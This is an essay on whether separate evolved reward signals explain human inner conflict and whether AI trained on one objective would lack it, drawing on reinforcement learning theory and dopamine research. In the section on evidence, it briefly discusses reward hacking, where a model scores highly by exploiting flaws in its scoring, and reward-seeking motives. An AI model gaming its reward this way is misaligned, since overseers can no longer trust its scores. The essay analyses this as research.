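# Evolved drives, training objectives and the origin of inner conflict in humans and AI

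## The argument and the terms it needs

Inner conflict occurs when two or more processes in one agent favour incompatible actions at the same moment, so that one has to override the other. People experience it over eating, smoking and putting off work, among other things. One explanation is that evolution gave the human brain several sources of reward, which can favour different actions. If that explanation is right, an artificial intelligence that learned from a single objective might not have inner conflict. Whether it is right depends on what happens at each step between natural selection and action, and those steps are easy to confuse.

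Whether the losing preference persists after a decision and keeps pushing against it is a better test of inner conflict than how hard the decision was. A dieter who has decided not to eat the cheese in the fridge, and knows why, may still crave it after shutting the door and have to resist for as long as the craving lasts. A shopper choosing between two cheeses may take longer and find the choice harder, but once one is in the basket, nothing keeps pulling the shopper towards the other.

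*Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, an essay on why people act against their own judgement, gives two examples. Someone who learns that doing the daily chores in a different order would save time will probably just switch. The same person may decide that checking the phone whenever they are bored is a bad habit and try to stop, but feel a growing compulsion until they give in. The person knows of a better option in both cases, but only in the second does something keep pushing them back to the old behaviour.

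The definition doesn't mention feeling, although people usually feel the process they are overriding. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* points out that a person can be fully aware of wanting to binge on Doritos while using willpower to resist. For a machine, we can leave experience aside and ask whether the overridden process still favours its action and still has some influence on what the machine does.

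### The argument

In numbered form the argument runs as follows.

1. Evolution built several reward signals into one brain. A reward signal is a number or chemical signal that strengthens whatever led to it.
2. Separate reward signals produce competing motives. Each one supports its own drive, meaning a lasting source of motivation for one kind of need or outcome, such as hunger or fear, and drives sometimes favour incompatible actions.
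3. Gradient training, the standard way of training neural networks, uses one training objective: a single quantity that the training process raises or lowers.
4. So an AI that comes out of such training may lack the inner conflict that people have.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, described the contrast between the first and third premises to Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He said that machine learning tends to use mathematically simple formulas to score a learner, such as how well it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), while evolution may have built many scoring formulas for different areas of the brain and switched them on at different stages of development. Marblestone called this a hunch and offered it to explain how brains learn so much from so little. His hunch does not include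 the further step to inner conflict.

The argument also has a logical gap. Its first two premises make multiple reward signals a cause of inner conflict, but they don't rule out other causes. To get from "one objective" to "no conflict", the argument has to assume that multiple reward signals are the main or only cause. The "may" in the conclusion weakens that assumption but doesn't remove it.

### How training works

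A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers inside it, billions of them in a large language model. Gradient descent is a method for adjusting them. It needs a score for how badly the network is doing, and it works out, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would make that score better or worse. Then it moves each weight a small step in the helpful direction and repeats:

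new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose training adjusts a single weight w to lower the score (w − 3)². At w = 0, the score is 9 and the slope is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6 and the score falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w closer to 3.

A loss is a score that training pushes down, and a reward is a score that training pushes up. Flipping the sign turns one into the other, but in practice they differ in how much information they give the learner. A loss usually compares the network's output with a known right answer, such as the word that actually came next in a text. A reward only grades what the learner tried and gives no information about better actions it didn't try.

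Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards of that kind. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* uses the example of a program that plays PacMan, and separates two algorithms in it. The inner one, the policy, looks at the pixels and puts out moves. The outer one is the learning algorithm, which edits the policy so that it tends to improve. In the simplest version the edit is

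change in weights = step size × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, the symbol ∇ marks the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest, and R is the reward that followed. A large R makes the action much more likely next time, and a negative R makes it less likely.

Training uses the number R to adjust the weights. The policy need not represent R, let alone aim to increase it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* illustrates this with a circuit that raises the probability of grabbing trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash scores well, training gives that circuit more influence. The agent acquires a disposition, a learned tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, and can keep it after the rewards stop.

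### The counterargument

A single training objective can have many sources. *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that grades the answer. Combining several rewards into one number before the agent learns from them is called scalarisation. In this example, passing three tests with a grade of two earns the same reward as passing two tests with a grade of three. Such combined rewards may well be the norm. *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* expects reward functions for advanced AI to be sums of components that differ in meaning.

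Developers first train language models to predict text by an enormous number of authors, then apply reinforcement learning in many environments, each a set of tasks with its own scoring rule. One environment may use tests to score answers, while another may use a grader that marks down harmful ones. These demands can conflict. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) considers a model trained to be both helpful and harmless. The model can learn never to threaten users without becoming less helpful, but learning to refuse work on unethical schemes may well lower its helpfulness score. According to the counterargument, mixed data and many environments therefore amount to several reward signals in practice, and could leave a model with competing dispositions.

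*The behavioral selection model* describes one form this could take. If developers use only a handful of reward functions, a model could earn the maximum reward with a separate motivation for each, a patchwork the essay calls a kludge. But the essay also gives a reason to expect more general motives, such as seeking reward for its own sake. Training favours them each time it adds an environment for which the model has no tailored motive but can work out what would score well. Ten environments might produce ten dispositions, while a very large and varied set might produce one that covers them all. Predicting the result requires some account of how the model generalises, not just the number of environments.

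The training text is another possible source of inner conflict. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* lists early training on human writing among the differences between AI training and natural selection, and suggests that human concepts may structure an AI's motives. Human writing is full of people struggling with themselves, and a model might learn that pattern by imitation, without any conflict between rewards.

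### Three levels

"One objective" and "many rewards" can each refer to different stages of the process, and much of the disagreement comes from comparing one stage in humans with a different stage in AI.

| Level | In an animal | In a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer criterion | Success in leaving copies of genes | The total training objective |
| Reward signals during learning | Signals in the brain that strengthen behaviour within a lifetime | Scores from tests, graders and reward environments |
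| Resulting dispositions | Habits, skills and learned wants | Learned tendencies in particular kinds of situation |

A trip to the fridge shows how the levels differ. According to Astral Codex Ten, evolution installed hunger, and the person worked out that they could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. Leaving copies of genes is the selection criterion, meaning what evolution in effect sorts by, and no organism has to represent it. Hunger acts during learning, and the trip to the fridge is a disposition.

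Evolution, too, has a single criterion at the top level. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many systems as having a slow outer loss, such as reproductive fitness, that trains and constrains a faster inner one. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) similarly describes evolution as changing the internal reward function across generations, and learning as changing behaviour within a lifetime. The many rewards of the first premise therefore belong on the middle level. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, they exist because survival and reproduction come far too late for a young animal to learn anything from them.

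The same arrangement is possible in software. In OpenAI's *Evolved Policy Gradients*, an inner loop uses gradient descent to train an agent from scratch on a task such as moving a gripper to a target. An outer loop measures how well the agent performs after training and uses only that measurement to adjust the loss the agent learns from. The loss is a different quantity from performance, so a single criterion in the outer loop does not determine what the agent learns from, or how many signals there are.

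The contrast between many and one must then lie at a lower level, and which level depends on what gradient descent is compared to. *Against evolution as an analogy* describes a comparison with natural selection, since both edit an inner algorithm from outside. The essay opposes using this comparison as a guide to how people will build advanced AI. In this comparison, the training objective corresponds to genetic fitness. Both are single, so the contrast disappears, and the open question is what kinds of internal signal gradient descent builds inside a model. Kokotajlo instead compares gradient descent to learning within a lifetime, and evolution to a company trying out one model design and training setup after another. Under his comparison, the training objective corresponds to the brain's own rewards. A contrast between many and one is possible again, but it holds only if the brain's rewards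 stay separate where the model's merge.

At the level of dispositions, an agent can have several goals without being in conflict. Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways to combine goals. In a weighted compromise, the agent trades them off, like a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity and keeps the rest. In an if-else compromise, it follows one goal in some circumstances and another elsewhere, like a careerist who rarely thinks about humanity but would make large sacrifices for a child drowning nearby. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that if-else compromises would feature prominently in a hypothetical advanced agent, and a 40% chance that weighted ones would. Neither compromise, as described, matches the dieter's situation, because inner conflict requires both goals to be active at once, with the losing one still motivating the agent. The donor can settle on a figure and stop thinking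 about it, and the careerist has only one goal active at a time.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence for the premise about the brain would show reward signals that respond to different outcomes and train different behaviour. Asterisk describes evidence of this kind in the fruit fly, which has roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own part of a learning centre. A finding that brains merge such signals into one value before any learning takes place would count against the premise, or at least against how the argument uses it.

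The claim that separate signals cause conflict is causal, so the best test would compare agents that differ only in whether their rewards stay separate. The premise would gain support if the agents with separate rewards stalled more, reversed themselves more, or remained more drawn to options they had rejected. Observations of people are weaker evidence. *Reward Is Not Enough* describes "within-brain battles" involving subsystems that have their own training signals, and gives the example of a narrow footbridge that a person knows is safe to cross.

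Several drives coexisting without conflict would be counterevidence, and this happens all the time. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* imagines a diner in Jurassic Park when velociraptors come in through the window. The threat system wins, the brain inhibits the hunger system, and the diner runs without still wanting to eat. Hunger can also stop competing with other drives once it is satisfied, and Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* notes how cheap satisfying it now is. Conflict that arose from a single reward would not refute the second premise, but it would weaken the assumption that multiple rewards are the main source. The phone habit might be such a case, since a habit and a slower plan could both have come from the same reward.

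Testing the third premise requires evidence from training itself. Developers do add the scores together, but the premise depends on whether the sum pushes the weights in a consistent direction. The argument is stronger if updates from different tasks mostly agree, and weaker if training on one task regularly undoes what training on another has built, even though the objective is formally single.

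The conclusion is the hardest part to test, because the same behaviour can have different causes inside. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. One coherent motive to seek reward could produce it, and so could a patchwork of narrower motives. Similarly, a model that wavers between two answers may be in conflict, like the dieter, or only unsure, like the shopper. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to find when the model settles on an answer, and then check whether whatever favoured the other answer is still active and affecting what the model does.

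## How evolution came to use many reward signals

Natural selection favors organisms that leave more copies of their genes, but hardly anyone wants copies of their genes. People want food, safety, company, status and much else. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky (2007) asks why evolution did not produce creatures that care only about reproduction. Such a creature would eat because it had worked out that eating helps it have offspring. It would give up sweets once they became harmful and see no point in sex with contraception.

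This creature could exist in principle. Even without a separate drive to eat, it would eat because it valued offspring and knew that starving animals have none. But it would have to know a great deal. To see the point of eating fruit in autumn, it would have to foresee that the sugar turns into fat, that the fat lasts through the winter, and that surviving the winter allows it to mate in spring. Even humans had no explicit concept of genetic fitness until the twentieth century.

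A signal that fires when sugar reaches the tongue requires no such foresight. It comes within moments of the bite, soon enough for the animal to learn which actions produce it. The signal is a proxy for reproduction because eating sugar went together with surviving and reproducing among the animal's ancestors. Yudkowsky's other examples of such proxies include rewards for building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings and forming alliances. Evolution produced many rewards because reproduction depends on many different things going well, and a signal for sugar doesn't help an animal learn to build a nest.

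When human ancestors became able to plan, they used this ability to get the old rewards. Natural selection couldn't replace those rewards with one explicit goal, because it can't redesign a whole system at once as a programmer can. People therefore still seek the old rewards when doing so no longer leads to offspring, as when they eat chocolate or have sex with contraception. Yudkowsky calls the result godshatter, a single goal that has splintered into "a thousand shards of desire".

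This explains why an animal needs proxies, but it doesn't settle how strong each one should be or whether they reach the animal as separate signals. Evolution could have added them up into one general sense that things are going well, and the fruit example would still hold.

### When a proxy beats the real goal

Two economists worked out when an animal does better with a proxy than without one. In the model of Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, an agent makes a single choice, such as whether to eat some food that is risky to get. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it doesn't, with probability q. The best rule for leaving descendants is to eat whenever p is larger than q. But the agent has only estimates of the two, p̂ and q̂, which it forms from noisy signals. Surviving is worth 1 to the agent and the act of eating is worth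 y, so it eats whenever

y + p̂ > q̂

If y is zero, the agent cares only about surviving to reproduce. Samuelson and Swinkels show that zero is the best value if the agent processes its information flawlessly, and that otherwise, except in special cases, another value is better. Suppose that after years of plenty an agent underestimates the danger of famine. It puts its chance of surviving without a meal at 0.80, when the true chance is 0.70. It correctly puts its chance with the meal at 0.75. It should eat, but if y is zero it refuses, because 0.75 is less than 0.80. If eating is worth 0.1 in itself, the total value of eating is 0.85, so the agent eats.

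Samuelson and Swinkels argue that correcting the beliefs would be much harder for evolution than adjusting the rewards. A taste for carrots can spread as long as animals with the taste do better, but inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take vastly more trial and error to evolve. Their model therefore makes the agent use one rule to turn every kind of signal into an estimate, and even the best single rule leaves errors for rewards to correct.

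The size of a reward therefore depends on what the animal fails to understand, and only indirectly on how important the rewarded behavior is. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate reward for courtship. On this account, an animal that understood the world better would need fewer rewards.

Samuelson and Swinkels's agent doesn't learn anything. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put learning into the picture and ran simulations. They kept two quantities apart: fitness, which the researchers count and the agent never sees, and reward, which the agent learns from. For a given kind of learner and a given range of environments, the best reward function is

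r* = the r that gives the highest average F(h)

where h is the whole life history of an agent that learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness it has collected by the end.

In their first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and these corners differ from one agent to the next. The agent gains a point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry, and a meal stops its hunger for one step. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step.

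Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave one number to every combination of hunger and thirst. These are the numbers in the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is nearly always hungry, and while it is, it loses an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone had some penalty of this kind. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents stayed well hydrated but ate too seldom. The search selected only for time spent not hungry, yet it produced agents that also had a reason to drink. Each agent still had to learn where the water was, since the location changed from life to life and no inherited reward could contain it.

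A second experiment produced something like play. The agent had to open boxes to get food, but in one version there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function made opening boxes mildly rewarding in itself. Agents with that reward practised on empty boxes and were ready when the food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

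The largest effect came in a follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it eats one, the next appears at the end of a different corridor, out of sight. The bird's learning method does not record where it has just been, so its model of the world predicts food in places where it has already eaten the worm. When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. The bird ate about 409 with the best reward function, which gave most weight to doing things it had not done recently.

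The extra reward made up for a defect in the learner. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, that an agent with limited abilities can serve its designer's goal better by pursuing a different one. This fits the economists' result that only a flawless agent should care about the outcome alone.

Singh and colleagues found their reward functions by trying candidates from a fixed list, which is very different from how evolution works. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) models evolution more closely, with a population of agents that inherit their reward functions. Agents that keep their energy up live longer and so have more children.

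The 2009 and 2010 simulations are limited as evidence about inner conflict because the agent receives a single number at each step. The penalty for thirst and the reward for eating are combined into that number before the agent learns anything. The agent has one set of learned values and, apart from occasional random moves, takes the action that scores highest. When it sets off for water, it has no second learner that still favours food. The simulations support the claim that selection for one thing makes many kinds of event rewarding, but whether a brain keeps those rewards separate is a question for neuroscience.

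### Hunger, fear and status

When an animal goes without food, cells called AgRP neurons become active in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that monitors the state of the body. Activating these cells is enough to make a full animal behave as if it were hungry. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained mice to poke a port for food when they heard a tone. Five well-fed mice completed 22% of the food trials after an injection of salt water, and 65% after a drug that activated their AgRP neurons.

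The reward comes from the food itself, in stages. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) recorded from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that helps animals learn from rewards. When thirsty mice drank, 22% of these neurons responded to the licking. About ten minutes later, as the water reached the blood, a second wave of responses began, involving 39% of the neurons. Liquid food pumped straight into the stomach activated 10% of the neurons during the infusion and 13% afterwards. Activating the AgRP neurons had no effect on the dopamine neurons by itself, but it changed how they responded to nutrients in the body, much as going without food does. Hunger therefore seems to adjust the strength of the reward from eating.

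These late signals reinforce the choice of what to eat or drink. Grove and colleagues gave mice two fluids, and the mice soon preferred the one that rehydrated them better. They did not learn this preference if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after each drink.

Signs of danger trigger fear, which reinforces avoidance. The animal becomes less likely to repeat what led to the danger and more likely to repeat what ended it. Trial and error is a poor way to learn about things that kill, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that evolution would make people especially afraid of dangers they can't safely test. The circuitry for fear is at least partly separate from the circuitry for food. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a review of reward learning, describes some dopamine neurons that respond more to good outcomes and others that respond more to bad ones. The two groups appear to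 get their input from different places. The first appears to send its output mainly to the nucleus accumbens, which is important for motivation, and the second mainly to the prefrontal cortex. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* lists threat and novelty among the other things that particular groups of dopamine neurons in mammals respond to.

Much less is known about status. The most detailed proposal comes from Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. He proposes a signal that is triggered when someone who is paying attention to you seems to feel good or bad. If they feel good, so do you, and the signal strengthens whatever you were doing. Over time this would teach people to seek credit, avoid blame and follow social norms. Byrnes thinks the signal comes from a few groups of cells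 in the hypothalamus, but this circuit is a hypothesis, and there are no recordings of it like those for hunger.

### One prediction error or several

Hunger, fear and status could have separate triggers and still feed into one learning signal. The standard theory of dopamine describes just such a signal, the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V is how much reward the animal expects from its situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later reward count for less. If an animal expects 5 units of juice and gets 8, with nothing more to come, δ is +3 and the actions that led to the juice become more likely. On this theory the whole brain learns from the same δ, and all the drives merge before learning begins. A 2019 review, *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, supports a version of this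 theory, describing the error response as much the same from neuron to neuron. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) offers a worked-out theory of how the drives could merge, treating all the body's needs as parts of one drive.

An experiment with rats is evidence against the simplest model, in which a learner stores a single value for each option. The rats learned that one lever went with pleasant sugar juice and another with horribly salty water. The experimenters then deprived the rats of salt, which they had never experienced before, and the rats went straight to the salt lever. A learner of the simplest kind would have kept avoiding that lever until it tasted the salt water again and found that it was now good.

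Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain this by giving each type of reward its own prediction error and its own learned value. The animal adds the values up only when it needs them, each multiplied by its present need:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose the salt lever has a value of +10 for salt and −8 for taste. A rat with enough salt gives salt a weight of 0 and taste a weight of 1, so the lever is worth −8. Salt deprivation raises the weight for salt to 1, and the lever is immediately worth +2, without any new learning. If needs never changed, learning a separate value for each reward would give exactly the same total as learning one combined value, so keeping rewards separate only helps an animal whose needs vary. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that planning could also explain the rats' behaviour, but they point out that animals without a cortex, such as flies,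 also adjust to their needs.

Their model predicts that some dopamine neurons should respond to the type of reward as well as to how much the animal wants it. To test this, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey, made while it looked at pictures that predicted different amounts of juice or banana. All 19 neurons responded more to rewards that the monkey valued more, and in 7 the response also depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. The researchers then shuffled the labels at random 1,000 times and never found as many as 7 such neurons. Two neurons fired well below their resting rate at the picture for the largest piece of banana, although this was the monkey's second-favourite reward. Most neurons carried a mixture of the two reward types, so the monkey did not have separate sets of neurons for food and drink. Millidge and colleagues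 call the test preliminary, and one monkey is very little evidence.

Mamaligas and colleagues looked for dopamine neurons specialised for food or water in mice and mostly didn't find them. One tone signalled that food was available and another that water was. In hungry mice, 72% of 84 dopamine neurons responded to both tones, and in thirsty mice 62% of 69 did. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other. But the size of the response depended heavily on need. In hungry mice, the average response to the food tone was about three times the response to the water tone. The researchers think the adjustment for need happens before the signals reach the dopamine neurons.

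Grove and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the mouse study with tones, studied what happens after the animal has swallowed. They found no correlation between a neuron's response to water in the body and its response to nutrients. They also measured dopamine release at seven places in the brain. Nutrients in the gut caused release at only one of them, part of the amygdala, while water in the gut caused it at several. A food cue and a water cue may therefore share most of their dopamine neurons, while the food and water themselves train different parts of the brain.

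Differences between dopamine neurons don't prove that there are several rewards. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes a model in which each neuron computes its error from a different part of what the animal perceives, so neurons could produce different errors for a single reward. Millidge and colleagues tested one version of this possibility and found that the type of reward explained their data better than the particular picture on the screen. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* reports that in rats and humans, too, dopamine neurons respond when an expected reward is swapped for a different one of equal value. The signal therefore carries more than the amount of reward, but it could teach the animal what is coming without giving it another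 thing to want.

The evidence supports the premise that brains have several reward signals, with some qualifications. Different needs have separate sensors, dopamine neurons partly mix the signals from those sensors, and some of the resulting signals go to separate places. The fly, with about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, is still a clearer example than any mammal. Nearly all the evidence from mammals is about food and water, so the idea that hunger and status train separate parts of a human brain goes well beyond it.

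### Why one side feels like the self

A person on a diet usually says "I want to lose weight, but I keep getting cravings". Hardly anyone says "I want cheese, but I keep getting urges to diet", though they could. Having several reward signals would explain why the two motives clash, but not why people identify with one and treat the other as an intrusion.

Byrnes describes the brain's reward function as having dozens of terms, such as pain being bad and eating when hungry being good. He proposes one of these terms, which he calls Approval Reward, as the signal for status. It begins with real encounters but generalises to imagined ones, so that people get the reward for doing what their friends and idols would approve of even when nobody is there. Byrnes thinks this happens to most people thousands of times a day.

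An imagined audience, unlike a real one, can see what a person wants. For most agents, wanting something matters only because it leads to getting it, so an agent that likes candy has every reason to be glad that it wants candy. Approval Reward breaks that connection because it responds to the person's own thoughts. Candy tastes good, but the thought of being someone who craves it feels bad, so the person wants candy and wishes they didn't. Conversely, many people dislike homework and wish they liked it.

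Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever they see it follow a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following rules, but not to take pride in following them, because the reward depends on what the owner sees and not on what the robot is thinking.

On this account, Approval Reward is the main source of the desires people endorse, and the other terms mostly produce what people call urges. The desire to diet feels like the person's own because they are rewarded for having it as well as for acting on it. The reward is also immediate. Byrnes gives the example of someone saving up for a car, who is probably enjoying the pride of it today, even though they seem to be suffering now for a benefit in three months. The dieter at the fridge would then be choosing between two immediate pleasures, cheese and self-respect. Stopping to think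 favors the diet further, because people make plans to resist their urges, such as not buying cheese, and seldom plan ways to give in to them.

The account is hard to test because one can always suppose an imagined audience that would applaud whatever a person endorses. It does suggest that which motives people disown should depend on whom they admire. For example, a smoker whose friends all think smoking is glamorous should feel the craving as their own. A simpler rival explanation is that people identify with whichever motive fits their long-term plans. That would also explain why a dieter identifies with the diet, without assuming any special reward.

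If Byrnes is right, having many rewards only partly explains what inner conflict is like for humans. He expects that an AI with several desires and no Approval Reward might feel torn between them, but without the internal battles people are used to. It would have no reason to regard any of those desires as foreign.

### The trouble with "layering"

People often describe the dieter's conflict as a fight between an old brain and a new one, with emotion and appetite in ancient structures deep inside and reason in a recent layer on top. The best-known version of this idea is the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's triune brain. In a passage quoted in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, he compared the inherited parts of the human forebrain to "three interconnected biological computers", which he traced to reptiles, early mammals and recent mammals. He also linked the model to conflict. According to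 *Neural and Mental Hierarchies*, he suggested in 1977 that the three parts might have trouble communicating because their anatomy and chemistry differ. Carl Sagan helped popularize the idea, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*.

Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen wrote *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020) to tell psychologists that specialists in brain evolution had rejected this picture long ago. Introductory psychology textbooks still teach that evolution added newer brain structures on top of older ones, and that the newer structures gave animals their more complex abilities. They say both claims are wrong.

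Comparisons between living animals contradict the first claim, because they show that evolution has mostly enlarged and reworked existing parts of the brain. The lamprey is a jawless fish whose ancestors split off very early from those of other vertebrates. *Five Breakthroughs*, a history of brain evolution, notes that the lamprey has a pallium, the part of the brain from which the neocortex developed in mammals, along with basal ganglia, a cerebellum and the other main divisions. The amygdala and the hippocampus, which the triune theory puts in the emotional layer, seem to have come from the pallium too. Biologists used to think that the neocortex went back only to a reptile-like ancestor about 300 million years ago, but *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* now traces its basic connections and functions to the first vertebrates.

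Some parts of the brain are older than others. The hypothalamus, which contains the hunger neurons, has a counterpart in animals from before the first vertebrates. But its age doesn't make it a separate brain with its own aims. Byrnes argues that urges and desires come from the same reward function, and he rejects the idea that urges come from the brainstem and desires from the neocortex. In his account, pride depends on inborn circuitry just as hunger does.

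The argument from evolution to many rewards requires only that selection made many kinds of event rewarding. It doesn't matter whether the circuits for them are old or new, layered or side by side. "Accumulation" would be a better word than "layering", since evolution can add a new reward while still changing the old ones. Yudkowsky's version does depend on timing, because it claims that animals learned from rewards long before any of them could plan well. If the brain regions humans plan with have such early origins, simple planning may have started earlier than he implies. That would barely weaken his argument, because no early vertebrate could have planned far enough ahead to consider its grandchildren.

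Without layers, however, there is no reason to think the dieter's craving comes from one part of the brain and the resolution from another. Mamaligas and colleagues mention earlier work in which going without food changed how a visual area of the cortex responded to signs of food, possibly through a route that starts at the AgRP neurons. A hungry person's cortex is probably involved in both the craving and the effort to resist it.

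## When separate rewards turn into conflict over action

A hungry and thirsty animal with food on its left and water on its right can walk toward only one at a time. Even if its brain has a separate reward signal for each need, something has to turn the two needs into one movement. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, point out that this can happen early or late. An agent can combine its rewards before learning, or learn about each reward separately and then add up the learned values. It can also let several learners compete for control and act on one learner's choice. Depending on when the agent reconciles them, the same two rewards can lead it to walk straight to the water or stand still until it starves.

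### Combining at the reward

The simplest form of scalarisation adds the rewards using fixed weights, for example by counting every drink as worth two meals. Fixed weights work badly for animals, because a drink is worth a lot to a thirsty animal and very little to one that has just drunk.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, solve this by defining reward through the state of the body. Each bodily variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set-point, the level at which the body works best. If h₁ is the current level of one variable and h₁* its set-point, then

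D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = D before − D after

The numbers n and m determine the shape of the function. Keramati and Gutkin call D the drive, although it covers every need at once, while hunger and thirst each cover only one. An outcome is rewarding if it moves the body as a whole closer to its set-points, and punishing if it moves the body further away.

When n and m are both 2, D is the straight-line distance. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water, so D is √(9 + 16) = 5. Eating enough to erase the food deficit lowers D to 4, for a reward of 1. Drinking enough to erase the water deficit lowers D to 3, for a reward of 2. The animal therefore learns to drink first in this state. If it had not been thirsty, the same meal would have earned a reward of 3.

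Thirst has cut the reward for eating from 3 to 1, though the food and the animal's hunger are the same. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in real animals: hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. In the formula, the effect comes from taking a root of the sum. When m is 1 there is no root, and the reward for a meal doesn't depend on thirst. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1, so a hungrier animal gets more reward from the same meal, and each extra unit of food adds less reward than the one before. The animal therefore prefers a reliable supply to a gamble with the same average.

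They also prove that an agent that maximises this reward keeps its body as close to the set-points as it can, provided that it discounts the future. If γ is the discount and D₁, D₂ and so on are the values of D after each step, the discounted rewards add up to

D at the start − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change the starting value of D, so it can get more reward only by lowering later values. Without discounting, rises and falls in D cancel out, and total reward depends only on the first and last values. Such an agent could go hungry for a week without losing any total reward, as long as it ate at the end.

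The formula allows one variable to get worse for a while if this makes the total deviation over time smaller. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of an infection, during which the body lets its temperature rise because the fever helps to restore other variables.

The environment can make an animal's needs conflict even when no separate learners compete inside it. In Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, a simulated four-legged animal learns to walk around and eat red and blue food, which supply two nutrients. The simulation copies a standard experiment in nutritional biology. When real animals can get only one food with the wrong balance of nutrients, they must eat too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or do something in between. Different species settle on different compromises. The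 simulated animals reproduced three of the known patterns, although they all learned from the same reward formula. The differences came from their metabolism, for example whether the body could convert a surplus of one nutrient into the other. Changing the weights on the two nutrients also shifted the compromise.

Those animals faced a real dilemma, but each had only one learner and one reward, like the hungry and thirsty agents on the grid. Scalarisation resolves the competition between needs before any motive for a particular action forms.

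The formula describes hunger, thirst and temperature better than it describes status, which has no obvious set point. It also requires the brain to merge its needs before learning, but the dopamine recordings suggest that the brain merges them only partially.

### Adding up learned values

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Russell and Zimdars (2003), keeps the rewards separate until the agent chooses an action. The agent consists of several subagents, each of which learns from its own reward. For every action, a subagent learns a Q-value, which is the total discounted reward it can expect from that action and those that follow. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

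Russell and Zimdars prefer this to a design in which subagents only recommend actions. Q-values give the arbitrator information about the stakes that recommendations lack. If the food learner only recommends going left and the safety learner only recommends going right, the arbitrator can't tell whether overruling one of them means a missed snack or a likely death.

The totals are correct only if each subagent predicts what the whole agent will do next. Two standard learning methods differ on exactly this point. Both correct a Q-value after each step by moving it towards a target:

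Q-learning target = reward + γ × (the learner's value for its own favourite next action)

Sarsa target = reward + γ × (the learner's value for the next action the agent actually takes)

Sarsa and Q-learning have the same learning target when a single learner always takes the action it estimates to be best. The targets differ when several learners control one agent, because another learner may choose the next action. Russell and Zimdars found that the agent as a whole learns optimal behaviour if its subagents use Sarsa, but generally does not if they use Q-learning.

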